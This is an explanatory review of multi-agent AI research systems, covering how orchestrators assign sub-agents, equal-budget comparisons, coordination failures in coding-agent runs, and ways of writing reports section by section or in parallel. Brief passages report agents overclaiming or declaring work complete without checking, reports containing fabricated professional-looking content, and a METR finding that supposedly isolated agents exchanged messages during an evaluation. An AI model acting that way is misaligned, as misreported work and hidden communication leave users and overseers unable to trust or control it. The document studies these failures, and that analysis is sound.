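- **Sources and tools:** search the web for company filings and industry statistics, and use news articles only to find them.
- **Boundaries:** leave out the 2021 shortage and government subsidies, which other sub-agents are covering.

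The boundaries prevent the duplication in Anthropic's example, and the common format makes the results easier to combine. Guidance on sources matters because human testers noticed that early agents chose content farms (sites that produce pages mainly to rank well in search engines) over academic papers and other authoritative sources. The choice of tool also matters, because a sub-agent that searches the web will never find something recorded only in a company's Slack messages.

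Having a user approve a plan with the line "current state of the semiconductor shortage" would not have prevented the duplicated searches, because the fault was in the assignments, which the orchestrator wrote after making the plan.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a well-divided task. The task was to find the number of extras, runs not credited to any batter, in a cricket match from the 1980s. The clues included an unusual dismissal, three players out without scoring and three run out. The orchestrator narrowed the search to five international matches and gave one to each of five sub-agents. All five received the same checklist, which covered the dismissals, the toss, the result, the player of the match and the extras. Their reports ruled out four matches. The orchestrator checked the scorecard of the remaining match itself and added the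 extras from the two innings, 20 + 14 = 34.

Each of these assignments named a different match, so they could hardly overlap, and the checklist made the reports comparable. A similar checklist might have prevented the error in the cargo-bike example, if the orchestrator had known to ask which sales each figure covered. The cricket sub-agents also depended on the orchestrator's list, so if the right match had been a domestic one, none of them would have looked for it.

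The orchestrator must also decide how much work a question needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules to the orchestrator's instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may take two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten sub-agents. Anthropic doesn't report how much these rules, or the fuller assignments, reduced wasted work.

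### What Anthropic measured in 2025

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic has not published the tasks, their number or the scores. If the 90.2% is a relative improvement on a scale that ends at 100, the single agent scored at most about 53 (100 / 1.902), which left plenty of room for improvement.

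Anthropic's example is also very easy to divide. The agents had to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split up the task and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic says teams do especially well on such broad questions, so the 90.2% figure may be a poor guide to performance on questions where each finding determines the next search.

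The team's better results came with higher token use. In Anthropic's data, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, which is about 15 / 4 = 3.75 times as many as a single agent. These are typical figures rather than measurements from the evaluation, so the team may have used more or less than that.

Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. However, the finding is a correlation, and Anthropic doesn't describe which runs it compared.

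That conclusion makes the 90.2% gain hard to interpret. Suppose the single agent scored 40 with 100,000 tokens and the team scored 76 with 375,000. A fair test would also run a single agent with 375,000 tokens, but Anthropic reports no such run. A score of 70 would mean that most of the gain came from using more tokens, while a score of 45 would mean that most came from dividing the work.

The models have also changed a great deal since then. In 2025, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. How large the agent team's advantage is probably depends on the model too.

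### Comparisons at equal budgets

Wu and colleagues ran several newer models on BrowseComp with and without parallel sub-agents "under the same budget". The last row shows Ling-3-Flash after they trained it to delegate.

| Model | Correct without sub-agents | Correct with sub-agents | Change in points | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | +9.1 | 1.67× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.9 | 1.39× |
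| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | +6.0 | 1.44× |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | −1.0 | 1.69× |
| Ling-3-Flash, trained | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 | 1.71× |

Four of the five gained 6 to 9 points, which suggests that dividing the search can help even without a larger budget. But Wu and colleagues don't define the budget, and they give token counts only for the runs with sub-agents. If the budget was an upper limit, the single agents may have stopped well below it.

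The two Ling rows are more informative because the model used almost the same number of tokens with sub-agents before and after training (about 331,000 and 337,000 per question), yet its accuracy with them rose by 15.5 points. Its accuracy without sub-agents rose by 7.5 points, so the other 8 points reflect a change in what delegation added. Token use therefore doesn't fully explain the results. A model also has to be good at writing assignments, carrying them out and using the results.

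The speed-up in the table is the total number of steps divided by the number on the longest path through the run. If an orchestrator takes 10 steps and its three sub-agents take 6, 8 and 16, the total is 40 and the longest path is 10 + 16 = 26, so the speed-up is 40 / 26 = 1.54. The measured values are far below the tenfold speed-up implied by Anthropic's claim that parallel work cut research time by up to 90%. But Anthropic's figure is a best case and includes the time saved when each sub-agent uses several tools at once.

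Results also depend strongly on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps in total. Teams with an orchestrator averaged 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because the agents could look into different aspects of a company at the same time. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, they scored 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for single agents.

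For web research, Kim and colleagues found almost no benefit from an orchestrator. On BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp, adding one raised a single agent's score by only 0.2% in relative terms. Agents that exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher than the single agent, while agents that worked in isolation, with a program joining their answers, scored 35% lower. The difference from Wu and colleagues' results might come from the newer models, the tasks or the way each team set its budget.

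Giving single agents and teams the same maximum also doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues' single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while the orchestrated teams took 27.7. Both had similar average budgets for reasoning tokens, but the teams' extra turns may have contributed even to the large gain in finance.

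There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win when budgets really are equal. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

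where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In their tests, single agents matched or beat five team designs at equal budgets of reasoning tokens, except at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct and parallel sub-agents 34.2%.

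The theorem applies less well to research agents because it assumes that the single agent and the team start from the same material. Sub-agents that search can bring back pages the single agent never opened, so their messages can add information that its context lacks. Tran and Kiela tested reasoning rather than searching, since their single agent answered in one model call. They also acknowledge that teams may do better when a single agent uses a long context poorly, as often happens in long research runs.

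A single agent may also fail to make good use of a larger budget. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, made a single GPT-5.5 agent continue until it had used as many model calls as an orchestrated system. The agent typically looked something up once and then repeated its answer. On one benchmark, only 5% of these forced runs used the web, compared with 98% of the orchestrated runs. The forced runs cost at most 62% as much as the orchestrated ones, despite the equal number of calls.

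Requiring an agent to delegate can make it read more of the material. In 1,200 runs with six models, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use sub-agents with agents that were not allowed to. Delegation raised the average share of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3%. Dividing the work and using more compute therefore partly overlap as explanations, since assigning parts to sub-agents is one way to make a model read more.

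A single agent can get some of the benefit of parallel searching without sub-agents. *CHART* (2026) trained two versions of the same model, one that searched once per turn and one that searched several times per turn, with about 25 searches per question for each. The parallel version was 4 percentage points more accurate and needed 4.4 times fewer turns. The reduction in turns is the more convincing result, because the test had 150 questions with one attempt at each, so 4 points is a difference of six questions.

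The case for teams at equal cost looks weaker on tasks other than research. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that teams did not beat a single agent at the same cost. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a small model on simulated household tasks.

### Self-Manager: an orchestrator that doesn't wait

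Anthropic's orchestrator waits for every sub-agent in a group to finish before it continues. One slow search can hold up the whole run, and the orchestrator can't redirect a sub-agent that has gone off course. Anthropic expected removing the wait to be worthwhile eventually, but warned that doing so would make results harder to coordinate and errors harder to contain.

*Self-Manager* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without this wait. Its orchestrator, the "main thread", can search, open pages or start more sub-agents while earlier ones are still running. At every turn it receives a list of its sub-agents with their assignments, status and running time, and it can stop any of them. In one run, it stopped a sub-agent early because it judged the work no longer necessary.

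They tested this on DeepResearch Bench against three agents that worked without parallel sub-agents, all using the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model. Self-Manager's reports scored 44.33, and the others scored between 40.51 and 42.77. Xu and colleagues also estimated time and cost from the number of tokens and tool calls in each run:

| Version | Time | Cost | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Manager | 130 seconds | $0.09 | 20.3 |
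| Self-Manager, but the orchestrator waits | 193 seconds | $0.07 | 21.6 |
| Self-Manager, but with one sub-agent at a time | 145 seconds | $0.07 | 19.4 |
| FoldAgent, which handles subtasks in sequence | 117 seconds | $0.05 | 18.3 |

Not having to wait reduced the estimated time by a third. Even so, Self-Manager was slightly slower than FoldAgent and cost 80% more, so its 2.5-point lead was not achieved on an equal budget either. The budgets also differed on BrowseComp-Plus, where Self-Manager made about 50% more tool calls than FoldAgent and answered 36.2% of questions correctly, compared with FoldAgent's 35.7%.

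Self-Manager's reports scored well for their text but poorly for their citations, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' claim that it beat the other agents on every measure. Only 25.5% of its citations passed the check, against 32.7% for ReSum, an agent that summarises its context as it works. Its reports had about two supported citations each, compared with 27 for Gemini's product and 34 for OpenAI's.

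Their study also estimates how much information is lost when a sub-agent reports back. A judge model listed the useful facts in the sub-agent's context and checked which of them appeared in its result. About 11.5% were missing. FoldAgent lost 19.2% when it condensed a finished subtask, and ReSum lost 25.2% when it summarised its context. Anthropic suggests another way to reduce such losses: having sub-agents save long results to files and send the orchestrator only a reference.

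Self-Manager's orchestrator can start and stop sub-agents, but it still can't send them messages while they run, and it receives their findings only after they finish. In the road-charging example, it would learn of the flawed evaluation only when the traffic sub-agent finished. It would then have to stop the air-quality sub-agent and start a new one with the warning in its assignment, or correct the air-quality findings afterwards.

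## How parallel sub-agents fail one another: evidence from recorded runs

Most comparisons of agent teams with single agents measure only the result, not what goes wrong between the agents. To find that out, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) read the records of 1,062 coding-agent runs for *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. Nobody seems to have done the same for research agents that divide their work, so the coding runs are the closest evidence available.

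### How the runs were collected and labelled

The study covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. All three can decide during a run whether to start sub-agents and what to assign them. Each attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents allowed and once without, for 2,124 runs in total. The tasks ranged from fixing a single bug to rebuilding whole programs.

Allowing sub-agents raised token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the level without them. Claude Code and Kimi Code solved significantly fewer tasks overall, and Codex's small gain could be due to chance. Claude Code did better on the longest tasks, solving 6 of 28 with sub-agents and 2 without, but its success rate on single bugs fell from 83% to 59%. The average run also took longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

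To label the failures, two annotators first read 50 runs and drew up a list of patterns. Three annotators then covered all 1,062 runs with sub-agents allowed, with two people labelling each run independently. They read each run alongside the same agent's attempt without sub-agents and the test results for both. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They found at least one failure in 650 runs (61%), and 804 instances altogether:

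| Category | What goes wrong | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | Agents overwrite each other's files or change a shared environment | 267 | 33.2% |
| Execution governance | Sub-agents stop too early, or the main agent ignores their failures or results | 233 | 29.0% |
| Task orchestration | Work has no owner, stays sequential in practice, or uses up the budget | 229 | 28.5% |
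| Global context | Requirements, agreements or findings don't reach the agent that needs them | 75 | 9.3% |

An instance is a fault in coordination, and the finished program may still work, as it did in several of the published examples, which passed all their tests. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have led them to look harder for faults in the unsuccessful ones. Because they labelled only the runs with sub-agents, the counts don't show how often a single agent makes comparable mistakes, such as declaring a task complete without checking it.

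### Exhausted budgets and overwritten files

Three of the 28 specific patterns make up half of all instances. In 154 cases the agent spent too much of its budget on delegation, in 128 a sub-agent stopped before finishing, and in 120 one agent overwrote a file meant for delivery.

Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, shows how a sensible division of work can still fail. The main agent wrote the common code and, 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute run, assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Two reported back before the deadline stopped the other 18, five of which had already saved some code. The main agent never combined or tested the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

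A research agent with limited time or tokens can fail in the same way if it waits for twenty searches and has too little left to write the report. Another Kimi Code run failed similarly. It had 17 sub-agents investigate how a log-highlighting program behaved but assigned none of them to write the replacement. The run ended while the main agent was still planning the code, and the result passed none of 785 tests. In a report, such a failure would be obvious because sections would be missing.

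Overwriting is less of a risk in most research agents. In LangChain's and Anthropic's systems, sub-agents return text to an orchestrator instead of editing a shared document. The risk returns if they save findings to shared files, as Anthropic suggests for long results. In one coding run, a sub-agent set up test files in a temporary folder. Another sub-agent deleted and recreated that folder for its own tests, and the first carried on with the wrong files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation, so designers need to verify that agents are isolated.

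### Missing requirements and missing agreements

The failures that most resemble those in the road-charging and cargo-bike examples were rare. Missing requirements (23 instances), missing agreements between parts (5), overloaded handoffs (4) and retries that repeat earlier work (25) made up 57 of the 804 instances, or 7%. They may be more common in reports. A main agent that writes code often sets up a shared interface before delegating, as Kimi Code did for seqtk, but sub-agents writing a report have no shared definitions unless the orchestrator writes them down.

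A missing requirement is something the user asked for that the assignment leaves out. Kimi Code had to rebuild icecream, a small Python package, so that importing everything from it would also import its metadata. It didn't tell the responsible sub-agent to update the list that controls this, and the sub-agent returned the file unchanged. The rebuilt package still passed every official test, so such an omission can go unnoticed even in coding. In the road-charging report, the equivalent is a revenue sub-agent that never learns the council has ruled out cameras.

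Without an agreed interface, sub-agents can each do their own job well and still produce parts that don't fit together. While rebuilding python-fsutil, a package for handling files, Kimi Code had one sub-agent write the code that reads a file's permissions and another write tests. The code returned the permissions as a number, but the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed the functions took different inputs than they did. The first test run on the combined package had nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests.

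In a report, the same failure produces two sections that use different definitions or dates. Suppose 100,000 cars a day entered the city in 2019, 80,000 in 2021 and 72,000 after the charge began. The traffic sub-agent compares the latest figure with 2019 and reports a fall of 28%. The air-quality sub-agent compares it with 2021 and attributes the cleaner air to a 10% fall in traffic. Both calculations are correct, but if the sections leave out the base years, a reader can't tell why they disagree or which figure shows the effect of the charge.

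*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* describes a more damaging case. The main agent, which was rebuilding an interpreter for the programming language Lua, wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests depended on this access. In the road-charging report, the revenue section depends on the traffic estimate in a similar way.

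### Overloaded handoffs and repeated work

A handoff can also fail by containing too much. In one Claude Code run, the program combined up to 60 findings from each investigation into a brief of 80,000 characters (the length of about 13,000 words of ordinary English). The sub-agent that received it was supposed to write code but started investigating the same questions again, and was interrupted before it had produced the required file. A writer that receives every note from six topics might also search again for facts it already has, or overlook the one that matters. But shortening the notes can remove details the writer needs, as when the phrase "sold to businesses" was lost in the cargo-bike example.

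In this taxonomy, repeated work means a retry that starts from scratch. In one run, Claude Code was converting a program called Clipper to Rust, and the sub-agents designing the conversion kept stalling. Each time, the main agent started a replacement with the same instructions and none of the earlier findings, so the replacement reread the code and reran the same experiments. When the deadline arrived after four such attempts, the only result was a configuration file.

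Clearer boundaries between assignments can't prevent this, though they can prevent duplicated searches like those in Anthropic's early system. If a sub-agent fails after opening thirty pages on enforcement costs, its replacement needs the queries already tried, the useful pages and a narrower question.

### Why a report hides its mismatches

Kimi Code found the permissions mismatch because it could run the combined package. A report can't be tested this way, so someone has to look for conflicts in it.

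*TVIR* (2026), which evaluates reports that combine text and images, counts a contradiction when statements can't all be true and the report doesn't explain the difference, for example when a quantity has two values with no mention of different periods or samples. The two traffic figures would count as a contradiction if the sections left out their base years. With the years included, they would be consistent, though they might still confuse a reader.

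*AlphaEval* (2026) describes investment reports that give the size of a market as $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion in the analysis, though each paragraph is plausible by itself. *ReportLogic* (2026) also found numbers that were individually reasonable but never reconciled within the report. Neither paper links these contradictions to parallel writing, and a single writer can contradict itself too.

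A checker for such conflicts also needs to be tested. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) plants four contradictions in each of four long documents, each between distant sections that are correct on their own. One contract, for example, sends all disputes to arbitration in one section and some of them to a Tokyo court in another. The experiment also includes versions without the planted contradictions, because otherwise a checker that reported a conflict in every document would look perfect.

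Code's advantage is limited because a test finds only the faults it covers. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* traced 15 cases in long team runs where a change to shared code broke other features. In 14 of them, the agent had tested the program after the change, but never with an input that would have revealed the fault. Similarly, an editing pass that checks a report for contradictory totals could miss contradictory dates.

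### When sub-agents help in coding

The same study compared Codex working alone with Codex allowed to use sub-agents, on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo the agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench it rebuilds a program and also has a working copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. Scores are the share of hidden tests passed:

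| Model and benchmark | Single agent | With sub-agents | Cost compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2× |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1× |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6× |

The gains are small and uncertain. Two runs with the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task. Hard ProgramBench tasks benefited more than the others, so the researchers looked for the causes of the gains in those tasks. They found evidence for three causes, none of which strictly requires sub-agents.

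The first is self-checking. Single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, however narrow those checks were. One rebuilt a database tool without ever connecting it to a database. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent checked more when one extra sentence told it to explore the working copy before writing code. On 16 hard tasks, that sentence raised its score by an average of 6.7 points at 50% higher cost, while sub-agents raised it by 8.8 points at 275% higher cost. The median gains were only 1.3 and 4.9 points, so a few tasks contributed much of the improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping. With that model, sub-agents added 2.8 points and the extra sentence added nothing.

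This lesson may not carry over to reports, because the instruction relied on having a correct program to compare with. On four NL2Repo tasks, which provide no working program, the researchers told the single agent to check every example in the specification instead, and it scored lower on all four. Similarly, a research agent has no correct report on road charging to compare with its own.

The second cause is fresh context. The researchers took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work either in the same conversation or in a series of new ones. Agents in new conversations made faster progress during the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were close in five of them. In the sixth, the agent in the old conversation spent the first hour on the one open item in its notes, while the agents in new conversations tested the program broadly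 and found other faults. A research agent could give its draft to a new session for revision, much as Cognition's reviewer works without the writer's context.

The third is modularity, the division of code into separate files and functions. On one task the single agent put 7,728 lines in one file, whereas the team wrote 22 files and scored higher. The researchers observed this link between modularity and score but didn't test it by changing the structure alone. Modularity is the least useful of the three for reports, because a plan already divides the text into sections and the harder problem is making those sections agree.

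### Failures found in research reports

The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, classified failures in about 1,000 research reports. Five language models described what had gone wrong, and the team and outside experts merged the descriptions into 14 types. Problems of reasoning made up 28.1% of the failures, retrieval 33.1% and generation 38.8%. These were the largest types, along with three that parallel work might plausibly cause:

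| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content that looks professional | 18.95% |
| Too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Departure from the requested content or format | 10.73% |
| Misunderstood requirements | 10.55% |
| Poor integration of information | 2.91% |
| Repetition | 2.51% |
| Poor structure | 2.26% |

The last three add up to less than 8%, much less than invented content and thin research, but this may understate coordination problems among agents that write in parallel. The shares combine many products and open-source agents, and the team didn't separate those that write in parallel from those that don't. The taxonomy also has no type for sections that contradict each other, so a report with two conflicting traffic figures might count as a failure of verification, or the models might not notice the conflict at all.

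Poor integration, repetition and poor structure tended to occur together, perhaps because agents that fail to combine their sources also fail to organise their reports. Parallel writing could contribute to both failures, but the correlation can't establish either explanation.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies unsupported claims, drift from the original request and neglected contradictions between sources as three types of failure in report writing. In the third type, an agent relies on the first or most prominent page and never checks it against the others. A sub-agent that reads only its own pages can't check them against conflicting pages that another has found, so isolating sub-agents could make this failure worse.

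### How errors spread under different arrangements

Kim and colleagues provide more controlled evidence because they varied how agents communicated and kept the tools and instructions the same. They also counted two kinds of error that matter for reports, contradictions (assertions that conflict with another assertion or with their own premises) and omitted context (failures to use information established earlier).

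| Arrangement | Contradictions | Omitted context |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% |
| Isolated agents, with outputs joined by a program | 16.8% | 24.1% |
| Agents that exchange messages | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Sub-agents under an orchestrator | 9.1% | 8.3% |

Isolated agents did no better than the baseline, but adding an orchestrator roughly halved their contradictions and removed about two-thirds of their omissions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator comparing the agents' results before combining them. None of their tasks involved writing long reports, so the size of these reductions may be different for that work.

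They report that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated ones 4.4 times, relative to a single agent, but these figures need more caution. They estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record, not the increase in wrong answers. Isolated agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. With an orchestrator, the failure rate was 53.7%, almost the same as for a single agent. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and overhead, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

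The isolated arrangement closely resembles the end of a run in LangChain's graph version, where a program joined the sections without comparing them. An orchestrator helps only if it receives the details that explain a conflict, such as the base years of the two traffic figures.

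## One writer or many: experiments on writing a report whole, in sequence and in parallel

After the sub-agents return their findings, a model has to turn them into a report. LangChain switched to writing the whole report at once because its parallel section writers had produced disjoint reports, but it published no comparison of the two methods. In a later experiment, a writer that worked through the sections in order did better than one that wrote the whole report at once. There is much less evidence on parallel writing. Two research agents from 2026, CogGen and SearchArt, write their sections in parallel, but their developers haven't compared this with writing the same sections in sequence.

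### What each writer can see

| Way of writing | What the writer can see | When a model can reconcile two sections |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | The plan or brief and all the findings | While writing |
| Sequential | The outline, the evidence for the current section, and the earlier sections or a summary of them | While writing the later section |
| Parallel | The outline, or its own part of it, and the evidence for its own section | After both drafts are finished |

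In the road-charging example, traffic had fallen by 28% since 2019 but by only 10% since 2021. A one-shot writer has both figures, and if the notes also give the base years, it can use one base year throughout the report. But it has to detect that the base years differ while handling the notes on all six topics.

A sequential writer that has finished the traffic section can use the same base year for air quality. But it can't look ahead, so if the evidence on air quality makes 2021 the better choice, it has to go back and change the traffic section.

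What a later section can take from an earlier one also depends on what the program passes on. The writer in *TVIR* receives only the titles, summaries and subsection structures of the sections already written. This keeps its context short, but if a summary mentioned a 28% fall without the year, the writer would not see the problem.

Parallel writers will use the same base year only by luck, unless the outline or their instructions specify one.

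### FS-Researcher: one agent collects, another writes

*FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that divides collecting evidence and writing between two agents with a shared folder. The Context Builder searches the web and fills the folder with notes. The Report Writer then writes the report from those notes, without access to the web.

The Context Builder saves the web pages it uses and links every statement in its notes to a saved page. An index file breaks the topic into parts and lists the notes on each. The agent works in sessions, three in the main experiments, and ends each by going through a checklist. For one item, the agent checks whether it can think of a question the notes don't fully answer. It adds any gaps to a to-do list for the next session.

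One request was to compare the world's ten strongest insurance companies on points such as financing, growth and dividends. The Context Builder made a folder for each company, a file defining the dimensions of strength, and a folder of comparisons between companies. A similar file defining "the market" could have prevented the error in the cargo-bike example, because both sections would have used the same definition.

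The Report Writer spends its first session on an outline and writes one section in each session after that. It looks up the notes it needs, writes the section and checks it against another list, which includes checking for passages that give facts without explaining why they matter. After the last section, it reviews the whole report and can reopen sections that have faults. It can take as many sessions as it needs.

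The draft is in the shared folder, so the writer of a later section can read the earlier ones. But no item on the published checklists covers whether the sections agree with each other.

### What happened when the writer produced everything at once

For the ablation, Zhu and colleagues kept the notes from the main experiment but had the Report Writer produce the whole report in one go. With GPT-5 as the model, the score on DeepResearch Bench fell from 52.76 to 47.63. Insight fell by 8.80 points, comprehensiveness by 4.90, readability by 4.80 and instruction following by 1.64. The drop in insight is large on the benchmark's compressed scale, equivalent to going from marks about 19% above the reference report's with section-by-section writing to about 16% below them with one-shot writing.

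Readability fell when the report was written in one go, which is surprising because such a report might be expected to flow better. Zhu and colleagues observed that one-shot reports tended to read like lists of facts, with little explanation or analysis. These reports still addressed most of the request, which would explain why instruction following fell least. Zhu and colleagues think writing by section helps because the writer keeps returning to the outline and notes.

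Both versions used the same evidence, so poorer research can't explain the difference. But the 5.13-point loss probably overstates the weakness of one-shot writing, for several reasons:

- The section-by-section writer had unlimited sessions and reviewed its work repeatedly. Some of its advantage may come from this extra effort. A fairer test would let the one-shot writer revise its draft for as long.
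- Zhu and colleagues state that they ran these analyses on 10 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, yet the scores they give for the complete system are identical to its scores on the full benchmark. If the two versions wrote reports on different sets of tasks, part of the gap may be due to the tasks.
- LangChain's redesigned agent also writes its reports in one call, and it scored 50.60 with GPT-5 in the same study. It was therefore only 2.16 points behind FS-Researcher, although the two systems differ in many other ways. The notes and instructions in FS-Researcher were made for a writer that takes one section at a time, and they may suit a one-shot writer badly.

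The ablation is still evidence against one-shot writing, but it doesn't support parallel writing, because FS-Researcher writes its sections in sequence. Unlike a one-shot writer, its writer can work on one section at a time and read the sections it has already finished. Parallel writers have only the first advantage, so they should keep most of the gain only if most of it came from working on one section at a time. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version that hid the earlier sections from the writer and kept everything else the same, which would have separated the two effects.

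Another of their ablations suggests that separating research from writing helps. When a single agent did both in the same sessions, the score fell to 42.41, a drop about twice as large as the one from one-shot writing, and insight fell by 16.89 points. Zhu and colleagues think the agent began writing before it had enough evidence. It also had only three sessions for everything, while the two-agent version had three for research alone and no limit on writing.

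### WebWeaver: only the evidence for the current section

A one-shot writer has to deal with all the evidence at once, and experiments in *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this alone makes reports worse. WebWeaver also has one agent for research and another for writing. Its planner alternates between searching and revising the outline, and attaches the identifiers of relevant evidence to each part. The evidence itself goes into a store outside the context window.

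For each section in turn, the writer retrieves the listed evidence, decides what to say, and writes the text. Before the next section, the program replaces the retrieved evidence with a short placeholder but keeps the finished text in the writer's context. On DeepResearch Bench, the planner stored an average of 112 pages per task, with about 67,000 tokens of evidence. The writer produced about 26,000 tokens in 25 steps.

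For the ablation, Li and colleagues gave the writer the entire store of evidence instead of a selection. This version also wrote the report in several steps, so the experiment tests how much evidence a writer should see at a time, not one-shot or parallel writing. The losses were nevertheless similar to those in FS-Researcher's one-shot test:

| Measure | FS-Researcher: whole report at once | WebWeaver: all the evidence at every step |
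|---|---|---|
| Insight | −8.80 | −6.75 |
| Comprehensiveness | −4.90 | −3.53 |
| Readability | −4.80 | −5.90 |
| Instruction following | −1.64 | −1.34 |
| Overall | −5.13 | −4.46 |

Citation accuracy also fell, from 92.13% to 86.73%. A writer working from more than a hundred pages has more opportunities to cite the wrong source.

The two systems used different models, so the columns don't measure the same thing. But they suggest that much of the one-shot writer's trouble might come from seeing too much material at once. That would favor parallel writing, since a parallel writer also sees only the evidence for its own section.

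Length might explain part of WebWeaver's advantage. The writer with selected evidence eventually produced longer reports, and judge models may favour length, as Sharma and colleagues suspected in ResearchRubrics. The gain in citation accuracy is harder to explain by length.

Li and colleagues argue against parallel writing. They say that writing sections separately often makes content and style incoherent, and that a single writer working in order can connect the sections. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

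### CogGen: parallel drafts and a reviewer

Like STORM, two other projects tried writing sections in parallel in 2024: AutoSurvey, which writes surveys of academic literature, and LongWriter, a project on generating texts of more than 10,000 words. WebWeaver's developers based the writer that had all the evidence on LongWriter's workflow.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogGen*, combine parallel writing with several steps meant to keep the sections consistent:

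1. A planner searches broadly and produces an outline and a shared collection of background material.
2. Each section's sub-agent receives a read-only copy of both. It searches for more evidence, which the other sub-agents can't see, and plans its section.
3. The program brings all the section plans together, removes duplication and adjusts the boundaries between sections.
4. The sub-agents write their sections in parallel.
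5. When all of them have finished, a reviewer reads the complete draft and looks for contradictions, repetition and imbalance. The planner uses its comments to revise the outline for another round.

The third step could catch problems that approving an outline can't, because the sub-agents make their plans after looking at sources. In the cargo-bike example, the plan for the section on manufacturers might include the fact that its figures cover only sales to businesses. A model comparing the plans could then detect that the section on market size uses a different definition. This works only if the plans include the definitions.

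The sub-agents can't change each other's sections while they write, because Tian and colleagues want to avoid what they call contextual oscillation, in which correcting one section creates a new conflict with another. Suppose a sub-agent changes the base year in the traffic section to match the air quality section. The revenue section, which used the old traffic figure, would then be wrong, and correcting it might affect the section on poorer households. The reviewer waits for the complete draft so it can consider all these effects together.

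To analyse this process, Tian and colleagues define a total for everything wrong with a draft:

E = Σ loss(cᵢ) + λ Σ conflict(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The loss is how far section cᵢ falls short on its own, the conflict is the amount of contradiction between sections cᵢ and cⱼ, and λ sets how much conflicts count. The program can't measure E directly, so the reviewer, a language model, gives each draft a quality score Q instead. CogGen accepts a revision of the whole report only if

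Q(new) − Q(old) ≥ ε,

where ε is the smallest improvement that counts. If ε is 0.2 and the old draft scored 7.0, a revision that scores 7.1 is rejected and one that scores 7.3 is accepted. Since the score can't rise forever, the revisions must eventually stop. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a model's scores are noisy, so they regard the rule as a useful heuristic rather than a guarantee.

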